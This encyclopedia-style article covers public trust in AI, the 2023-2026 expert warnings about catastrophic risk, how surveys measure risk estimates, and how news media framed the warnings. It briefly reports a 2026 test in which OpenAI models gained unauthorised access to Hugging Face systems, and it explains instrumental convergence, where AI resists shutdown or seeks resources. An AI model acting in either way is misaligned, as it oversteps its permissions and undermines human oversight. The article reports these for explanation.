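# Public trust in AI and in the experts who warn about it

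## The warnings, and how surveys measure trust

Public trust in artificial intelligence includes both how far people rely on AI systems and how far they believe the people who talk about those systems, including those who call them dangerous. Researchers have studied trust in machines for decades. Trust in the warnings became a separate subject in 2023, when well-known AI researchers and company heads began to say publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This was a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first chatbot to reach a mass audience. Some meant existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future. Most surveys and experiments on how people took these warnings come from the United States.

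Several of the people who warn about AI run frontier AI companies (firms that build the most capable models), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Because they earn their living from the technology they describe as dangerous, much of the research measures what the public thinks of the speakers as well as the danger.

### From the pause letter to the superintelligence statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, but no leading laboratory paused training.

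In early May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's language models, announced that he had left Google, saying he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on his employer. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published the 2023 extinction statement, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three frontier AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement contained no specific demands, which made it easy to sign, and it was short enough for pollsters to read out in full.

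The superintelligence statement of October 2025, also from the Future of Life Institute, went much further. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did people from well outside the field, including Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the frontier AI companies did not sign.

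### The September 2026 slowdown call

The heads of AI companies spoke out in 2026, after their staff had. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. Its signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wanted the tools to be available if a slowdown became necessary, but did not yet call for one.

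On Tuesday 8 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X. Coxon was 27 and had spent three years working on the first and largest stage of training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026). He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger leads alignment work at Anthropic, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

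Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), four days later, on Saturday 12 September, and gave two reasons for his change of mind. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. His other reason was an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models, during a test, gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. He feared that within six to twelve months more capable models with similar faults could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

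His plan had three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier AI company would give a team of outsiders the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for its rivals.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
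- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify that the other was complying.

Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still.

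Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies continue training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm they are safe. He also wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of that time. Yet he signed the extinction statement that same year. People who issue warnings can believe in the danger without supporting a particular remedy, and there is no reason to expect the public to be different.

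Two rivals backed Amodei within hours. Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed, called the embedded evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) quotes both replies. By the end of 12 September in California, Hassabis had written that the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Of the three, only Altman made a specific commitment. He later explained that progress would remain rapid under pacing but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

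Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, objected. In a post on X he argued that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, and that companies face "significant liability" if they cause harm. He added that Meta had held back its own Muse agent for several months to make it safe and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would", as quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He repeated the point to NBC News later in the month and complained of "rhetoric that is filled with doom", according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). By then plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against four of his rivals were making much the same argument, as Constantin noted in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* (2026). President Trump blamed "very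 negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen".

A reader can take what the companies did next as evidence of bad faith, or as evidence for Amodei's claim that no company can slow down much while the others do not. In early November, ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to appoint them voluntarily, but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Amodei has since written a second essay setting out principles for legislation, including embedded evaluators and a speed limit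 on self-improvement, as Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

### Four things that surveys call trust

A pollster who asks "Do you trust AI?" may get a clear percentage without knowing what it measures, because "trust" covers at least four attitudes. The invented questions in this table show how a survey might measure each attitude separately.

| What a person trusts | A question that would measure it | What the answer leaves open |
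|---|---|---|
| A system's answers | How often does a chatbot give you accurate information? | Whether its maker is honest, or the technology safe |
| A speaker's competence | How well do AI scientists understand the risks of AI? | Whether they tell the public what they think |
| A speaker's motives | Do the heads of AI companies speak for the public's good or their own? | Whether they are right |
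| Institutions | How confident are you that the government can manage AI? | Whether there is much to manage |

People form these attitudes from different evidence, so they can hold one without the others. Trust in a system's answers comes largely from use. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and help with spreadsheets sees fairly quickly whether the results work, and may come to rely on it every day. But they can't learn from this whether a much more powerful system would stay under human control, so they may be satisfied with the chatbot and still fear what AI could become. Researchers call trust calibrated when a person's reliance on a system rises and falls with its actual reliability. High trust is therefore not good in itself, because it can exceed what the system's reliability justifies.

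Source credibility is how competent, honest and well-meaning an audience thinks a speaker is. An audience can accept a speaker's competence and still doubt his motives, as Amodei's case shows. Few listeners would doubt that the head of Anthropic knows a great deal about AI, yet by his own account his warnings have brought accusations of hype and of "regulatory capture", the charge that a company wants rules that it can meet and smaller competitors cannot. Fortune reports the sceptics' argument that talk of a threat to humanity makes the product seem all-powerful. Coxon felt the need to deny that his resignation was a "marketing stunt". Having left his job, he could deny it more credibly than a chief executive whose company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But resigning shows sincerity at most. A listener could believe that Coxon meant every word and still doubt that three years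 of training models qualify anyone to forecast the end of the decade.

Trust in institutions concerns what happens after people believe the warning. Someone may consider the scientists expert and honest but think the government is incapable of acting on what they say. Someone else may worry little because they assume regulators are handling the problem, and in a survey their answers would look like disbelief in the danger. The proposals of September 2026 depend on these kinds of trust to different degrees. Embedded evaluators would substitute for trust in motives by checking what the public cannot, though the public would then have to trust the evaluators. Coordination between governments requires a lot of trust in institutions. Zuckerberg's alternative requires the public to trust that liability and customer demand will keep each company careful.

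### How to read a poll

The first thing to check is how the pollster found the respondents. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. For example, the pollster might draw home addresses at random from a postal list and invite one adult from each. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who take online surveys, usually for small rewards. The pollster picks respondents from the panel, then weights their answers, counting some people more heavily, until the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for traits the pollster did not measure, and people who volunteer for online surveys may well feel differently about technology than others do. Probability samples also need weighting, because most people ignore the invitation, but they still tend to be more accurate. In 2023, Pew Research Center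 compared the two types on questions whose answers were known from government data and similar sources. The probability samples were off by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

Random selection also allows the pollster to calculate how far chance alone could have moved a result. This is the margin of error, usually given at 95% confidence:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

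Here p is the share of respondents who gave an answer, written as a decimal, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the result of a random sample and the true figure. It is multiplied by 1.96 because about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Suppose half of 1,000 respondents say they trust AI scientists. Then p(1−p) is 0.25, dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025, the square root is about 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or about 3 points either way. But a national poll of 1,000 may include only 50 members of a group singled out in a headline. For 50 respondents, the same calculation gives 0.139, or about 14 points, so a reported 50% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from 36% to 64%.

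Halving the margin takes four times as many people, because n is under the square root. The margin is also wider for a comparison. If two separate polls of 1,000 each find a share near one half, the margin on the difference is about 4.4 points, so a rise from 50% to 53% may be due to chance. Weighting widens the margin a little more. The formula has no strict justification for an opt-in panel, since nobody knows what chance each person had of being sampled. Some pollsters report a margin for such panels anyway, on the assumption that weighting makes the volunteers behave like a random sample.

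A poll's margin of error doesn't account for the wording of the question, which can matter far more. In an experiment that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62% of Americans said that the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a comparable group said that it should forbid them, although the two policies are the same. Wording also matters in polls about the AI warnings, because the 2023 letter called for a pause, the 2025 statement for a prohibition and Amodei for pacing. Supporters of any of these could say yes to a question about "slowing down AI", so the result is weak evidence of support for any one of them. Answers also depend on whether the question mentions a drawback, such as losing ground to China, or the experts who support the measure.

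Answer options can affect results in a similar but less visible way. Many people with no settled view will choose "not sure" if the pollster offers it and pick a side if not. A headline saying most people are "concerned" may combine those who are "very concerned" with a larger number who are "somewhat concerned". Asking people to rate the danger of AI by itself also gives different results from asking them to name the country's most important problem, because only the second question measures salience, the importance of an issue relative to others. Someone can call the risk of extinction serious when a pollster raises it but rarely think about it otherwise.

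## What AI researchers believe about the danger

The 2023 extinction statement lists only people who chose to sign it, so it can't be used to estimate how many of their colleagues agree. Most AI researchers have never issued a public warning, and newspaper readers seldom hear from them. In surveys, most researchers give catastrophe a small but real probability, but very few name it as their biggest worry. The two findings come from different research teams, who disagree about which was the right question to ask.

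### Where the 5% figure comes from

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the best-known survey of AI researchers, which was also the largest up to that time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. The group wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI research venues, and paid those who replied. In all, 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%.

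One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. For example, if five researchers answered 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65%, the median, or middle answer, would be 5% and the mean would be 16.2%. If the highest answer were 15% instead, the mean would drop to 6.2% but the median would still be 5%.

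AI Impacts put two other versions of the question to randomly chosen groups of respondents. With the words "within the next 100 years" added, the median was again 5%. When the question specified human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 19.4%. Respondents were evidently giving rough impressions, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Other groups gave lower figures in a 2022 survey, cited by Grace and colleagues, when asked the stricter question of how likely AI was to cause actual extinction by 2100. AI experts gave a median of 3%, and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, gave 0.38%.

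About 68% of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from highly advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. About 35% of the researchers surveyed said slower progress over the next five years would make them most hopeful for humanity, 38% said faster progress, and the rest preferred the current speed. More than half (55%) thought other people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

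These findings are now three years old. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Views may have shifted as much again since then.

### Did the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a survey on AI risk after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that someone will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Not every researcher accepts that premise, and Dietterich argued that almost any answer given under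 it could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents had done anything like a careful risk analysis.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey because it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funders, several of which support effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good possible with limited resources and ranks AI among the main threats to humanity.

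Dietterich's point about the premise fairly describes one question, in which respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for the worst outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%. The three questions specifically about extinction or disempowerment did not include that assumption, and the answers were at least as high, so the premise is unlikely to have produced the 5%.

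AI Impacts' longer reply, its *FAQ*, is mostly about who answered the survey. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People with so little interest in the subject are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey to raise an alarm about it, so it is hard to argue that worried volunteers produced the result.

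The reply is less convincing on whether asking the question at all affected the answers. Every version of the question mentioned extinction and asked for a number, and such estimates can change greatly with the way the question is asked. In one experiment, college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts objects that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. But Grace and colleagues accept that something similar might affect AI researchers.

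AI Impacts also concedes that its questions combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. The group says the questions were still worth asking because people used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The survey disproves that claim even if 5% is a poor forecast.

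### What researchers name when nobody prompts them

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London designed a survey to avoid forecasts. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as people with special access to the future and hides how varied their concerns are. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people, picked at random from those with AI papers in an online repository, and analysed 4,260 responses. The respondents worked in 92 countries. A quarter were in the United States, and about three quarters worked at universities or research organisations. The team did not pay participants and reports a response rate of 7.6%, although AI Impacts puts it at 4% and considers the methods weaker than its own.

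The survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. The table shows some of the results.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
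| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

The 3% figure for existential risk depends on how the coders categorised the answers. Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control of future AI. Four related categories cover alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient AI, unspecified fears about safety, and human disempowerment. Adding them to existential risk brings the total to at most 12% of researchers, or less if some answers fell under two categories, so nearly nine in ten named something else.

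Both surveys can be right. A researcher might give AI a 5% chance of ending human control of the future and be almost certain that it will spread false information. She would then answer "5%" to AI Impacts and "misinformation" to the UCL team without contradicting herself. Similarly, homeowners asked what worries them most about the house may mention damp or the mortgage, but they would still put the chance of a serious fire above zero, and most of them buy insurance.

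An open question that allows one answer records the worry foremost in each researcher's mind, but not their other worries. A probability question doesn't measure how prominent a worry is. The AI Impacts respondents ranked the dangers much as the UCL respondents did. Asked to rate eleven scenarios, 86% of them said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. It is therefore wrong to report that only 3% of researchers think AI could cause extinction, or to conclude from the 5% median that half of them live in fear of it.

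### Tools and agents

The answers range from zero to well above 50%, which suggests that researchers are picturing different kinds of machine. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people on how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Respondents counted as experts if they had taken graduate courses in machine learning or had worked in the field for a year. Two thirds were academics, and only about ten were AI safety researchers.

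The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Respondents in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The first group wanted highly capable AI sooner than the second did. Much of the disagreement about risk may therefore be about what AI will become.

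Field also found that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and since the two shares add up to 121%, at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both statements. A person can think a danger deserves professional attention and still think the most prominent warnings exaggerate it, so the 78% figure doesn't measure support for the public warnings.

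Many respondents did not know the ideas behind the warnings, including instrumental convergence. This is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. A system built to prove theorems and one built to sell shoes would both do better if nobody switched them off, and both could use more money and computing power. Safety researchers worry that a capable system might resist human control for this reason, even without any hostility towards people. Field writes in the summary that only 21% of respondents had heard of the idea. The detailed results are less stark. They show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

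Respondents who knew the safety literature were more worried, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so this knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Being worried could also have led people to read about safety, rather than the reverse. Field also had each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings, and opinions hardly changed. With so few respondents, however, the survey could have missed a modest effect.

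### How experts compare with the public

In 2024, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked experts and the public many of the same questions for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew defined experts as people in the United States who had written for or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences. These conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so Pew included some of the people Mitchell had criticised the AI Impacts survey for leaving out. The expert results represent only the 1,013 who replied, because there is no list of all AI experts to weight the answers against. The 5,410 members of the public came from a probability sample.

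| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned that AI will give people inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | about 60% |
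| Little or no confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public but hardly more trusting of the institutions in charge of it. Their views also varied by employer and gender. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. A panel with a different mix of experts could therefore produce noticeably different results.

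British data also show that researchers are more hopeful than the public. In the UCL survey, 9% of researchers said that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 government survey. But both groups chose the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparison too precisely, because the researchers they surveyed came from all over the world.

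*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) provides more recent figures from a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. In April and May 2026, 57.5% of these experts and 42% of the public participants expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. The expert figure is close to Pew's, while the public figure is more than twice as high as Pew's. The samples differ, and Pew also let people answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", so the higher public figure does not show that Americans have become more positive about AI.

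The panel expects slower progress than the company heads who dominate the news. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that leaders of frontier AI companies were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, while the panel's median expert expected much less. In spring 2026 the median expert still expected AI to outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation only in 2050, assuming that this happens this century. But the panel may be too cautious. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

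People inside a frontier AI company expect more still. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared Anthropic's employees with US adults in *The AI expectations gap*. The company surveyed 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results. Among the employees, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the employees thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Yet the two groups had similar views of what AI can do today.

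Employees of one company are not a representative sample of AI experts. They chose to work there, and many of them stand to gain if the company's predictions come true. They may also know more, since they use AI at work more intensively than almost anyone else. Of these employees, 59% said AI cuts the time they need for suitable tasks to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the adults who use AI at work. Among both employees and the public, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups differ mainly over how capable AI will become, and much less over what capable AI would do to jobs.

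## How news coverage selects and frames the warnings

Most people who heard about the AI warnings did so through journalists, who decided which warnings to cover, whom to ask for comment and what to put in the headline. Even the one-sentence extinction statement was covered in different ways. On the day it appeared, CNN (2023) told its audience that industry leaders were "quite literally warning" of a danger as serious as nuclear war, and described them as pleading for regulation. The Columbia Journalism Review reported sceptics' view that industry leaders were hyping the threat for their own benefit. Both outlets reported what people had really said, but CNN presented an emergency and the Review a dispute about motives. Communication researchers call this framing, which means presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out.

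Single examples prove little about press coverage of AI, because news outlets publish so many articles that a critic can find some to support almost any complaint. To learn what is typical, researchers use content analysis, in which they sort texts into categories by fixed rules and compare the counts.

### How a content analysis works

The results of studies of AI news coverage depend on the outlets, period and search terms that researchers choose. A search for "AI" also returns stories about Air India. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) started with 48,201 articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and kept the 8,924 that were really about the subject. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (University of Málaga, 2024) had to remove headlines about Shakespeare because Google's chatbot was then named Bard. Paywalls are a more serious problem, because programs that collect articles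 from the web usually can't get past them. As a result, the largest studies mostly cover free news sites, while some of the most detailed studies cover *The New York Times* and its peers.

Researchers then write a codebook, a list of categories with definitions and rules for doubtful cases. For example, it might specify whether a story about terrorists using AI to design a virus counts as existential risk or as misuse, and whether a joke about the *Terminator* films counts at all. Two or more people then code the same sample of articles without consulting each other. If they often disagree, the definitions are probably too vague.

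The share of articles on which coders agree can be misleading, because they would agree on many by luck. Suppose two coders read 100 articles and agree on 90 of them, and each marks 20 as being about existential risk. If they had marked their 20 at random, both would have said "yes" to 4% of the articles (0.2 × 0.2) and both "no" to 64% (0.8 × 0.8). Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Cohen's kappa shows how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the coders covered:

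kappa = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32 ≈ 0.69

So 90% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. With these numbers, both coders put 15 articles under existential risk, and each put another 5 there that the other did not, so they agreed on only 15 of the 25 articles that at least one of them marked. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a similar measure called alpha, advised researchers to aim for at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80.

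Many researchers now have a language model do most of the coding, which lets them cover tens of thousands of articles. They check the model against a sample coded by people. Precision is the share of the model's picks for a category that are correct, and recall is the share of the articles belonging in that category that the model finds. The F1 score combines the two and is 1 for a perfect model. If recall is higher than precision, the model overcounts the category. For example, with a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.63, the count would be about a fifth too high, because 0.75 / 0.63 is 1.19.

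None of these checks can tell whether the categories make sense. Two coders can apply a bad definition with perfect consistency.

### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

British newspapers were writing about AI and human extinction long before chatbots became popular. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk" and found about 200 in UK newspapers, the earliest from 2007. For years the same few people appeared in them, including the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and, from about 2015, Elon Musk. Geoffrey Hinton joined them in 2023. Nerlich read the articles without formally coding them, so her survey is more reliable on who spoke than on how often they did.

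The main study of how ChatGPT changed the news covers the six months before and after its launch on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, based in the United States, Britain and India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, or more than sixfold. (The paper's summary says tenfold, which doesn't match these counts.)

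A program then labelled the situations described in every sentence that mentioned AI. In a sentence about artists warning against AI images, for example, it would label a warning, a speaker and a topic. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, a modest change compared with the growth in the number of articles. Multiplying the shares by the monthly averages gives about 50 such articles a month before the launch and about 377 after it. Readers of these sites would therefore have seen far more talk of danger even if the tone of the average article had stayed the same.

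The researchers also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One coder judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other coder's figures were similar. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The share about broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one coder's count. The two coders agreed on more than 75% of the sentences, but this figure isn't adjusted for chance agreement. The collection ended on 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so it covers the pause letter and Hinton's resignation but hardly anything later.

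The Málaga study covers the same twelve months and found a similar surge in ten European and American newspapers, from 273 headlines about AI to 1,409. Negative headlines became more common and positive ones less common. The researchers also built an index of "AI anxiety" from features of the headlines, such as whether they presented AI as acting and whether the wording suggested an uncertain future. The index rose by 61% in regional newspapers but fell by 7% in national ones such as *The Guardian* and *Le Monde*. However, it measures unsettling language, which does not always involve a prediction of catastrophe.

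### How much of the coverage is about extinction

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, measured how much news coverage dealt with existential risk. They collected 42,853 English-language articles published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm or risk from AI and sorted those harms and risks into categories, so one article could fall into several.

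| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk came fifth of the six categories reported. The researchers started with twelve but reported only those that GPT-4o recognised reasonably well, so existential risk's place among all twelve is unknown. The 7.2% amounts to about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of all the AI articles in the collection.

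These figures are approximate. Two people who coded a sample of 1,060 harms agreed almost perfectly (alpha of 0.97), but GPT-4o's average F1 score against their coding was only 0.60. Even with a large error, existential risk would remain far behind jobs, deception and privacy. The order is broadly similar to the one AI researchers gave in the UCL survey.

Across all the countries, 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk, compared with 6.8% from left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, looks at American outlets separately and compares the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period. In this study, GPT-4o sorted harms from 12,385 articles into seven categories and did much better, with an average F1 of 0.90.

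In the American part of the sample, 43% of articles from right-leaning outlets covered malicious use of AI, compared with 36% from left-leaning ones. Economic and environmental harm appeared in 26% of the right-leaning articles and 37% of the left-leaning ones. When covering discrimination, right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives, while left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour.

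This second study has no separate category for existential risk. It includes extinction under the safety and failures of AI systems, a topic that about 20% of the American articles covered. Allaham and colleagues report that, on this topic, right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that could wipe out humanity or escape human control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break. They quote examples but don't say how common each theme was. Only about 460 of the American articles came from outlets rated as right-leaning. The American right probably gave extinction somewhat more attention than the left up to 2024, but neither study measures the difference.

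The newest comparison, by Piper and Pearman, is about tone. They used two language models to identify each article's moral, meaning the lesson a reader would take from it, and to rate the article as positive, neutral or negative. The articles were published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to have a moral about caution.

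North American outlets covered AI less negatively than they covered other subjects. In a random selection of their articles on other subjects, 41% were negative. When the researchers compared articles of similar tone, the regional gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15 points to 5. Most of the apparent alarm about AI may therefore reflect the way North American journalists write about everything. Some of the contrast may also come from the other regions, where several major English-language outlets are state-owned.

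### Whom journalists quote

The best evidence on sources comes from just before ChatGPT's release. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied 208 articles on AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles, with alpha scores for intercoder agreement generally above 0.80.

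People from companies appeared in 155 of the articles, and researchers or other experts who were not from companies appeared in 134. Politicians and officials appeared in 35, former company employees in 32 and activists in only 8. The coders also noted whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. University researchers counted as having a stake if they were developing it.

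| People cited | Articles | Mostly about benefits | Mostly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

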